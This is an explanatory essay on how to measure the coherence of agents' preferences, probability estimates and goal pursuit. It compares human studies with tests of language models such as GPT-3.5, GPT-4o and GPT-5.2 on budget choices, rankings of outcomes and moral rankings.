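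The score also depends on which budgets the experimenter chooses. If a shopper always spends everything, and their income rises while prices stay the same, no two of their purchases can conflict, so even someone who picks at random will score 1. A score of 0.95 therefore means little until we know what random choosers would score on the same budgets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) simulates random choosers for this comparison.

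### Probabilities that don't add up

Afriat's index applies to what an agent buys, and other measures apply to what it believes, or at least to the probabilities it states. Take the agent that gave a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure how far such estimates are from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. If q₁ to qₙ are the agent's estimates and p₁ to pₙ are consistent ones, then

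Incoherence = the smallest possible value of d(p₁, q₁) + … + d(pₙ, qₙ),

where d is some measure of the distance between two probabilities. One choice is d(p, q) = 2(p − q)². The nearest consistent estimates for the coin are then 45% and 55%. Each differs from the agent's estimate by 0.15, so the incoherence is 2 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.15² = 0.09. For any event and its opposite, the formula simplifies to (q₁ + q₂ − 1)², which here is 0.3².

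An agent has a good reason to move to the nearest consistent estimates. Suppose its penalty is the sum of the squared errors of its estimates. If the coin lands heads, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 for the original estimates and 0.605 for the corrected ones. If it lands tails, the penalties are 0.45 and 0.405. The correction lowers the penalty in both cases. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that correcting inconsistent estimates in this way always lowers the penalty, as long as the distance matches the penalty and the penalty rewards honest forecasts.

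The theorem allows many distances, and the choice can change which agent counts as less coherent. Squared distance treats a move from 50% to 60% the same as a move from 0.1% to 10.1%, while a common logarithmic distance makes the second error about 18 times as large. The larger penalty seems right for a nuclear engineer, for whom one accident in ten is vastly different from one in a thousand, but it may be too severe for someone who just gives rough answers.

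Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the distance from coherence as the largest profit that someone betting against the stated probabilities could guarantee, per dollar of total stakes. If the agent would pay a total of $1.30 for a $1 ticket on heads and a $1 ticket on tails, selling it both guarantees a profit of 30 cents on stakes of $2, so the score is 0.15. The score always equals the smallest amount x such that the estimates can be made consistent without changing any of them by more than x.

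The limit on stakes is essential because, without it, an agent off by a rounding error would look as bad as one that gives heads and tails 90% each. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats sure-loss bets as a yes-or-no test, on the grounds that anyone who can win a cent for certain can win a million dollars by raising the stakes.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models about the next day's returns on particular stocks. For each stock, they asked 14 questions about which of four ranges the return would fall in, with every question in a separate session. In an especially bad case, a model gave 40% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to one or the other. That is 3.34 percentage points more than the sum of the two, and dividing this gap equally among three bets gives a score of about 0.011.

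The models' average scores differed by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Their accuracy differed much less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the formula doesn't require this.

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and it gave the same answer every time to 95% of the questions. Most of its incoherence therefore came from answers that conflicted with one another every time, and such conflicts can make even an extremely repeatable model easy to bet against. Error-incoherence, which depends on variation between attempts at the same question, would not measure these conflicts.

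The score also depends on what else the model reads. It rose when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and rose much more when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Asking all 14 questions together reduced it almost to zero. Adding questions to the test cannot lower the score, because each one gives the agent another chance to contradict itself.

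The probabilities a model states may not match what it believes, if it believes anything, so Hess and Levine suggest looking at its internal activity instead. Researchers would train several simple programs to read a probability for each claim from this activity, and then measure how far the readings are from the nearest consistent set of probabilities. A small distance would be some reason to say that the model has beliefs about the claims. A large distance could mean that it has none, or that the programs failed to find them.

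### Beliefs and preferences together

An agent may state consistent probabilities and have consistent preferences, but ignore the probabilities when it chooses. Andrews's newest index is meant to detect this. Suppose someone can buy tickets that pay €1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay €1 if it stays dry. They buy some in the morning and more in a separate experiment in the afternoon, when the prices have changed but the forecast has not.

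| Budget | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | 60 cents | 30 cents | 40 | 20 |
| €150 | 30 cents | 60 cents | 100 | 200 |

The Afriat index for these purchases is 1. The larger basket would have cost €120 in the morning, when the buyer had only €30, so the morning's choice doesn't show which basket they prefer.

But no single estimate of the chance of rain justifies both purchases. Buying more rain tickets when they cost twice as much makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the afternoon purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. This assumes that each extra euro is worth no more to the buyer than the one before, and that each experiment pays out separately.

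Andrews's index, E, works like Afriat's, but it shrinks the payoffs instead of the budgets. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e, and E is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. Multiplying by 0.5 turns 40 into 20 and 200 into 100, so neither purchase is lopsided any more, and E is 0.5.

Nobody seems to have used the index on language models yet. It is also stricter than some people would like, because many sensible people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, and no single probability fits that preference. Andrews mentions that this preference may even be desirable in an AI facing real uncertainty, and suggests researchers could use weaker tests that permit it.

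### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Unlike the measures so far, maximum entropy goal-directedness starts with a named goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much better that goal predicts an agent's behaviour than chance does.

Their example is a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it. They first imagine a range of noisy cheese-seekers, one for each level of success. Each reaches its level and is otherwise as random as possible, so the method doesn't assume that only a perfect mouse wants cheese. They then take the cheese-seeker that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. For a series of decisions,

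Goal-directedness = the average, over what the agent does, of the sum of [log₂ P(action) − log₂(1/number of options)],

where P(action) is the probability that the best-fitting seeker gives to each action the agent takes. If there is one decision with two options, the best-fitting seeker picks the goal option exactly as often as the agent does. Calling that probability p, the formula becomes

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

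| How often the agent picks the goal option | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give the 80% mouse a score of 0.19.)

The score falls quickly as an agent's choices approach chance. An agent that picks the goal option 60% of the time scores close to zero, because a coin toss predicts its choices nearly as well. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as highly as one that seeks it 90% of the time, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for an agent that does worse than chance.

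Scores add up over decisions. An agent that picks the goal option in 90 out of 100 similar decisions gets about 53 bits, while one that picks it in 10 out of 10 gets 10. The second agent is more single-minded, but the first has given us more evidence that it has the goal. Comparing agents on tasks of different lengths would require dividing each score by the number of decisions.

If researchers don't know the goal, they can try a whole class of goals and keep the highest score. This brings the measure closer to coherence, but the result depends heavily on the class. The agent from the first section, which prefers A on even days and B on odd days, scores 0 if the only goals allowed are wanting A and wanting B, because it picks each half the time. If goals can also depend on the day, it scores a full bit every day. We can't use the formula to decide whether to call the agent fickle or credit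 it with an unusual but steady goal.

With a large enough class of possible goals, any agent that never acts at random can get the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. They recommend choosing goals about results in the world.

A score of 0 does not prove that an agent has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. The mouse may badly want to reach the black hole, but its movements can't show this because every movement leads there. MacDermott and colleagues accept the general point and describe their score as a measure of the evidence that an agent has a goal.

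The score also covers only the situations in which researchers observed the agent. A thermostat scores well on keeping a room at 20°C. In Levine's example, if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would keep making a cold room colder. An agent that still reached its goal after such changes would need some understanding of how its actions affect the room.

Researchers must also decide what the agent believes, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. Someone who walks to the shops on a Sunday may want milk and not know that the shops are closed, or may know they are closed and want some exercise. A measure that assumes one of these explanations could rate the walker as fully coherent in pursuing a goal they don't have.

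### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations for a system's behaviour, a goal and a simple rule for reacting to its surroundings. This is a better comparison than one between a goal and chance. The laws of motion predict a falling stone's curved path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. The moves of a program that plays chess or Go well are easier to explain by supposing that it wants to win.

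If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four balloons. An agent, in this test, is something that heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, also with occasional deviations. Their published figures imply roughly these odds:

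| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gives much stronger odds than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and a longer route has more steps where the predictions of the two explanations can differ. So the odds measure how confident we should be that the triangle has a goal, not how consistently it pursues that goal.

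The difference is clearest when the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it, and goes to another. If an agent can have only one goal, the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device. If an agent may occasionally change its goal, the same path gives odds of about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The number of goal changes needed to explain the path might be a more useful measure of coherence than the final odds, but Orseau and colleagues did not propose this.

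The answer also depends on the list of goals. If the triangle's goal were to visit every corner of the grid and the list didn't include it, the calculation could not detect that goal and might well classify the triangle as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and they call their definition of agency relative.

### The measures on the four tests

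| Measure | Does it assume a goal? | Can a trivial goal score high? | Does it mistake lack of skill for lack of purpose? | Can people and models take the same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat index | No, only that more is better | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Distance from consistent probabilities | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Andrews's E | No, but it assumes caution about risk | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
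| Goal-directedness | Yes, one goal or a class of them | Yes, if the goal is the agent's own actions | Yes | With difficulty |
| Agent or device | Yes, a list of goals | Only if the goal is on the list | Less often | In simple settings |

**Assuming a goal.** A measure that assumes no goal can't miss an unexpected one, which is useful if an AI might have goals its developers don't know about. But it can't reveal what the goal is or whether it is good.

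**Trivial goals.** A one-line program that always spends half its money on each of two goods has an Afriat index of 1, whatever the prices. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example for probabilities, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly consistent but almost certainly wrong. An agent can easily avoid contradictions by ignoring most of what happens around it, so a high score on these measures is more impressive if the agent also does well at something difficult.

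Measuring goal-directedness partly avoids this problem. MacDermott and colleagues studied simulated agents on a windy grid with a cliff, and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The score for pursuing the goal fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed. When the researchers searched a class of possible goals instead, the score stayed high, because the agents were heading for the nearest goal squares and that narrower goal predicts their movements better.

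A low goal-directedness score can reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of purpose. A mouse that goes the right way 60% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may care a great deal and have a blocked nose. Its score is 0.03 bits in both cases unless the researchers know what the mouse can smell and include that in the calculation. Everitt and colleagues address this problem more directly by comparing agents with the best they could do given their abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a study of GPT-OSS-20B on grids, began with ordinary capability tests for the same reason.

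The measures without a goal have a milder version of this problem. A shopper with firm preferences who misreads a price may contradict themselves, and so may a forecaster who is bad at adding percentages. A language model may score better than a person on either test because it is better at arithmetic. Researchers could check this by giving the model and the person a calculator, or by using sums so easy that neither gets them wrong.

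People and language models can both choose from a list of goods or state a probability, so the first three measures in the table suit a comparison best. Calculating goal-directedness requires researchers to test different behaviors in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but usually impossible in a person's working life. It also requires many decisions in similar situations. These are easier to collect from a model, which can start the same task a thousand times without boredom or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results.

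Some newer measures have no human version. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, and nobody can read such probabilities from a person. If a model may answer only A or B but assigns a 3% probability to other answers, its completeness score is 0.97.

Another approach is to have a judge rate coherence instead of calculating it with a formula. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that rates a system's purpose and coherence by levels, rising to "robust coherence" in complex tasks. The test draws on how American courts and philosophers have thought about human intent, so it might be adapted for people. Such ratings can cover behaviour that no formula handles yet, but people differed widely when they ranked entities by coherence in Sohl-Dickstein's survey.

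Even the simplest tests must account for what the person or model can remember. A person who answers 14 related questions in one sitting can recall the earlier answers and adjust the later ones. A language model that answers them in 14 separate sessions can't, and GPT-OSS-120B was far more consistent when it saw all the questions together. Andrews also recommends giving a model a fixed role for each set of questions, since there is no obvious reason why its answers as a cautious pensioner should match its answers as a gambler.

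## Consistency of choice in humans and language models

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a budget test to 1,182 adults from an online panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that a computer would pay out only one account, chosen with equal probability. One round might offer 80 points in the first account, 40 in the second, or a mixture, such as about 27 in each. A cautious person would stay near the even split, while a gambler would put everything in the first account. Both can be consistent, as long as their choices fit one set of preferences as the exchange rate between the accounts changes.

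The Dutch sample in the 2013 working paper averaged 0.881 on the Afriat index, where 1 means no contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though they faced 50 budgets instead of 25 and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people scored about 0.05 lower than young people, and people with low incomes scored about 0.03 lower than people with high incomes.

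Someone who always puts every point in the first account scores 1 on the consistency index, because their choices never conflict. But whenever the budget buys more points in the second account, they could have had a bigger prize at the same odds by choosing that account. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping them should make no difference to a sensible person. With these mirrored choices included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

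Among people who managed their household's money, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The main estimate covers 517 households and controls for income, education, age and family structure. Adding past income hardly changed it. So the index seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment, but it could partly reflect skill with numbers, and having money may also give people practice at managing it.

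### When noise looks like a cycle

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people's preferences are ever really circular. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles were, apparently because they ignored small differences in probability. Suppose the gambles are a 30% chance of €50, a 35% chance of €45 and a 40% chance of €40. Someone who ignores a gap of 5 percentage points will prefer the first gamble to the second and the second to the third, because the prizes are bigger. But they may notice the 10-point gap between the first and the third, and prefer the third.

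Michel Regenwetter and colleagues replied in 2011 that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and that this can make consistent preferences look circular. One cause is that people sometimes pick the wrong option by mistake. If someone firmly ranks A above B above C but picks the wrong option one time in ten when comparing each pair, their three answers will form a cycle 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9).

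People also change their minds. Suppose someone ranks three meals A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over a year, they choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These majority choices form a cycle, even though the person's preferences are consistent on any single day.

Researchers can test this explanation. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for a mixture of rankings the three rates cannot add up to more than 2. Three rates of two thirds add up to exactly 2, but three rates of 70% would add up to 2.1, and no mixture could explain them.

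People's choices mostly pass consistency tests that allow for noise. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, cite several studies in which human choices, including moral ones, fitted consistent rankings under suitable models of noise. A raw count of cycles can therefore mislead, because a person with firm preferences who chooses carelessly may produce more cycles than a careful person without firm preferences.

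### The same budgets for people and GPT

The most direct comparison is *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 347 Americans and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The task was to spend 100 points on two goods at 25 different sets of prices. It had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. GPT did each version 100 times.

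The researchers also tried two changes. One was to state prices the other way round, as if a shop replaced "one euro buys two apples" with "an apple costs 50 cents". The other was to offer a list of 11 options instead of a free choice. These are the average Afriat indices:

| Goods | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
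| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the usual wording, GPT scored slightly higher than people on all four versions and made no contradictions in 81% to 95% of runs. The task was hard enough to expose careless choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves. Both changes lowered GPT's scores more than people's.

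GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The test was also fairly easy. Andrews points out that it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, although a model can be given far more of both than a person would tolerate. With only two goods, an agent whose preferences form a longer loop must also contradict itself on some pair of purchases. Andrews also mentions a 2025 study in which giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, made its choices much less consistent. By contrast, GPT-3.5's scores did not change when Chen and colleagues told it to act as an elderly person or a young child.

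### Whether GPT had learned the answers

A model trained on a large part of the web has presumably learned from many worked examples of how a sensible consumer divides a budget. It could imitate them without having any preferences of its own about meat or tomatoes.

GPT's response to prices partly supports this. With the usual wording, it bought less of a good as the price rose, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. With the prices reworded, the correlations were −0.05 for risky assets, −0.12 for delayed money and −0.50 for food. For money shared with a stranger, the correlation was +0.27, so GPT tended to buy more of the more expensive good. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT defaulted to splitting the points evenly because "50-50 split" is a common phrase in texts about sharing.

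Chen and colleagues also estimated how much weight each chooser gave to the two goods, where 0.5 means equal weight.

| Weight on | People | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of two risky payoffs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Money today | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Money for oneself | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Meat | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A second number measures how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other. It was between 0.47 and 0.52 for GPT in every version, but ranged from 0.33 to 0.98 for people. GPT treated the choice between itself and a stranger almost exactly like the choice between meat and tomatoes. That looks more like one rule for dividing 100 points than four sets of preferences.

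If GPT's consistency came from textbook examples, it may disappear in situations that don't resemble them, so its origin affects how well we can predict GPT's choices. The origin arguably shouldn't affect whether GPT counts as coherent under a definition based on choices, since someone who learned to budget at school is still consistent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which studies newer models, also distinguishes whether a model's economic choices are coherent from whether it ignores irrelevant features of the question. It describes models that behave like "textbook rational agents" when choosing investments, but leaves open whether the same preferences persist when a model reasons at length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

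### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question several times in both orders to estimate how often the model preferred each outcome.

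Next, they looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a range of utilities with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the standard curve that converts such a score into a probability. For example, if x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict a model's choices, the closer it is to having one utility function.

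The predictions improved steadily with model capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. More capable models also assigned gambles values closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

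This is the best evidence that more capable models make more consistent choices, at least when the outcomes are very different. But there are several reasons to be careful with it.

The more capable models also agreed more with each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If stronger models are better at reproducing a ranking that most writers share, they will be more consistent without having acquired goals of their own. Combining answers from both orders of the options can also hide inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, and the method would record it as indifferent between them.

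Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' attitudes to delayed money fitted a pattern common in humans, in which a payment's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, and then more gently. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.5n. It takes $1,000 now over $1,400 next month, because the later payment is worth only $933. But it prefers $1,400 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, since these are worth $187 and $143. A year later, it would want to switch to the $1,000. The researchers asked only about money now versus money later, so they did not observe such a reversal, but the pattern implies one. In this respect, larger models seem to have become more like people without becoming more consistent.

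### Adding a neutral answer

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries again, but allowed "no preference" as an answer. It gave that answer for every pair. When they removed that option, it favoured some countries over others. They concluded that the answers resulted largely from how the questions were asked.

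The neutral answers do not settle whether GPT-4o favours some countries over others. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that it might deny favouring any country if asked outright. Similarly, people who say that all lives are equal may still give most of their charity to causes at home. If GPT-4o were completely indifferent, its forced choices should have come out about even. But the imbalance could have come from something unrelated to value, such as which country's name tends to appear in hopeful sentences, and forced choices cannot distinguish such a writing habit from a weak preference.

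Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a separate task, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values, such as indulgence or restraint. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

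*Utility Engineering* appeared before this criticism, but it had already tested whether wording mattered. It translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions in the middle of long software logs. GPT-4o's rankings stayed very similar across all these changes, as did those of its smaller version. None of the tests added a neutral answer.

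Both sets of results can be right, because the overall ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay almost the same while many close choices flip. A typing error in the question might change a choice between a kayak and a horse, but it will not make an asteroid strike more attractive than a kayak. An agent loses little by its own standards when it reverses a close choice once, but a trader who could trigger the reversals by rewording the offer could charge it a small fee each time.

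### Moral choices in newer models

Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested harder choices on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without step-by-step reasoning. They asked each model which of two behaviours was worse, where each behaviour violated a different one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

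In 36 of the 60 sets, the options that the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking. If coin tosses had decided the favourites, only about 1 set in 400 would have fitted one. But in only 8 sets did the model give at least 90% probability to the higher-ranked violation in every pair, and 6 of those sets came from GPT-5.2. Even when a mixture of rankings was allowed, only 13 sets fitted.

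Much of the apparent disagreement between the 60% pass rate and the cycle rate of under 1% in *Utility Engineering* may come from how the two teams counted. Each set contains 35 triples, and a single cycle is enough to fail the whole set. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, only about 70% of sets would have no cycles.

Inconsistency caused by the order of the options is harder to excuse. When Wasson and colleagues swapped which violation came first, the ranking, or the pattern of cycles that prevented a ranking, changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. People's moral judgements also depend on order, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in models.

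Averaging each model's 12 sets hid most of this inconsistency, and four of the five models appeared to have a single moral ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study did. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The same could happen in any study that averages over different wordings or orders before checking for consistency.

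In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare items within four sets of 50: jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with independent random errors could not explain the answers, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

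Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many separate rankings each model's answers seemed to combine. An older and a newer model from each of two families gave these results, where 1 means a single ranking and an asterisk marks an unreliable estimate:

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
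| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The newer, larger Gemma was more unified than the older one about whom to sacrifice, but less unified about jokes. The newer Qwen was more unified about jokes and cities, but not about whom to sacrifice. These results do not suggest that consistency rises with scale on every subject, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the newer models differ from the older ones in training as well as size.

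Some of the inconsistency comes from confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the seven models, combined several rankings of cities by population. Two of them put Denver third out of 50, close to New York, while the most common one put it 41st. Population is a fact, so this model needs better information rather than firmer preferences. Larger models usually know more facts, which may explain part of the rise in consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found. But a model that knows very little may also be consistent, repeating the same poor ranking every time.

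### An argument that models cannot be fully rational

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that some inconsistency is unavoidable because of how language models choose their words. The argument applies whether software takes the model's most probable word or draws one at random. Suppose the probabilities in a model's answers reflect uncertainty between four rankings:

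| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

A ranks above B in the first and third rankings, B ranks above C in the first and second, and C ranks above A in the last three. Each of these groups adds up to 60%. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves it open to a money pump.

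Something similar can happen with stated probabilities. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right:

| Forecast | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose a language model draws on three forecasts about events A and B, which can't both happen, and answers each question with the figure it considers most probable. It answers 30% for A and 40% for B. But it also answers 30% for "A or B", because two forecasts with a combined weight of 60% give that figure. Its answers therefore imply that "A or B" is less likely than B alone. If it bought tickets on A and on B at these prices and sold one on "A or B", each paying $100 if its event happened, it would lose $40 whatever happened. A person could instead average the three forecasts,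 which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and their sum, 46%, for "A or B".

Goldstein's argument works only if the model is quite uncertain. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the model follows it in every comparison and the cycle disappears, at least when the software picks the most probable answer. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain, because uncertainty helps them predict varied text. But developers train models by rewarding good answers, which can make the models much more certain. In half of its sets, GPT-5.2 gave at least 90% to the higher-ranked violation in every pair. A model that reasons before it answers could also write down a ranking, or calculate an average, and then answer from it.

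Randomly sampling a model's answers makes them less consistent. If the model gives any probability to two different rankings, it can contradict itself by following one in its first two answers and the other in its third. How much this matters in practice depends on how often it happens. A model that contradicts itself once in a million choices falls short of ideal rationality, but it would be far more consistent than any person.

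Goldstein also anticipates the reply that if all the questions come in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and keep the later ones consistent with them. A powerful model could then be coherent within each conversation, even if it took a different view in the next one. Goldstein calls this an agent of the context, as opposed to an agent of the model. He also suggests that if the remaining inconsistency left a dangerous AI unable to avoid money pumps, people might use the pumps to take away its resources.

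A model's internal preferences could also be more consistent than its answers suggest. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. Discussing similar work on beliefs, Goldstein objects that such internal states don't guide a model's output the way beliefs and desires guide human action. For most practical purposes the output matters more, because anyone who trades with a model does so through its output.

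### One model many times or one person twice

Memory, boredom or a change of mood can affect a person's second answer to a question, but not a model's if the question is repeated in a new conversation. Wasson and colleagues did not need to repeat their questions, because they could read the probability of each answer directly. A strict test can therefore be harder for a model to pass than for a person. A model may fail for giving the wrong option a probability of 50.1%, but nobody could detect such a small lean in a person without asking the same question thousands of times.

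Software settings, which have no equivalent in people, can make a language model look more or less consistent than it is. Suppose a model gives tea a probability of 60% and coffee 40%. If the software draws answers at random according to those probabilities, the model will choose tea about 60 times in 100. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model will choose tea all 100 times, even though its probabilities are the same.

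GPT-3.5's budget scores stayed high and changed little when Chen and colleagues made its answers more random. All 100 of their runs came from one model, so it is unsurprising that GPT's preferences varied less than those of the human participants. More runs would measure GPT-3.5 more precisely but provide little evidence about language models in general.

Comparing one model with a crowd can make individual people seem less consistent than they are. Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers about whom a runaway car should hit, and estimated that the answers combined about 2.6 rankings, compared with 1 for Gemma 4 31B. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. But these answers came from many people, each of whom may have been perfectly consistent while disagreeing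 with the others.

To test people and models under more similar conditions, researchers could ask a model all the questions in one conversation and let each person see their own earlier answers. They could also run a separate test in which the model answers each question in a new conversation and the person answers the questions weeks apart, with other questions in between, though the person would still remember more than the model.

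## Keeping to a goal over long tasks

A model that ranks 500 outcomes consistently may still be unable to work towards one result for a week. Long tasks test a different aspect of coherence, which is also more practical if Soares is right that finishing them requires returning to the same goal after every surprise.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed grading AI by the time a human expert would need for a task. A system is a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t for each task. The system has no time limit. A 1-second AGI beats people at quick trivia, recognising objects and spotting ungrammatical sentences. A 1-month AGI would beat them at founding a company or writing a large piece of software.

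Some readers replied that how a person uses the time matters more than how much they have. A chess grandmaster can find a good move in one second because of twenty years of practice. Summarising a ten-thousand-page book might take a person a month, but an AI could probably do it long before it could usefully spend a month designing a new kind of laser sensor, which requires inventing concepts nobody has written down. Ngo answered that a really good summary would need new concepts too.

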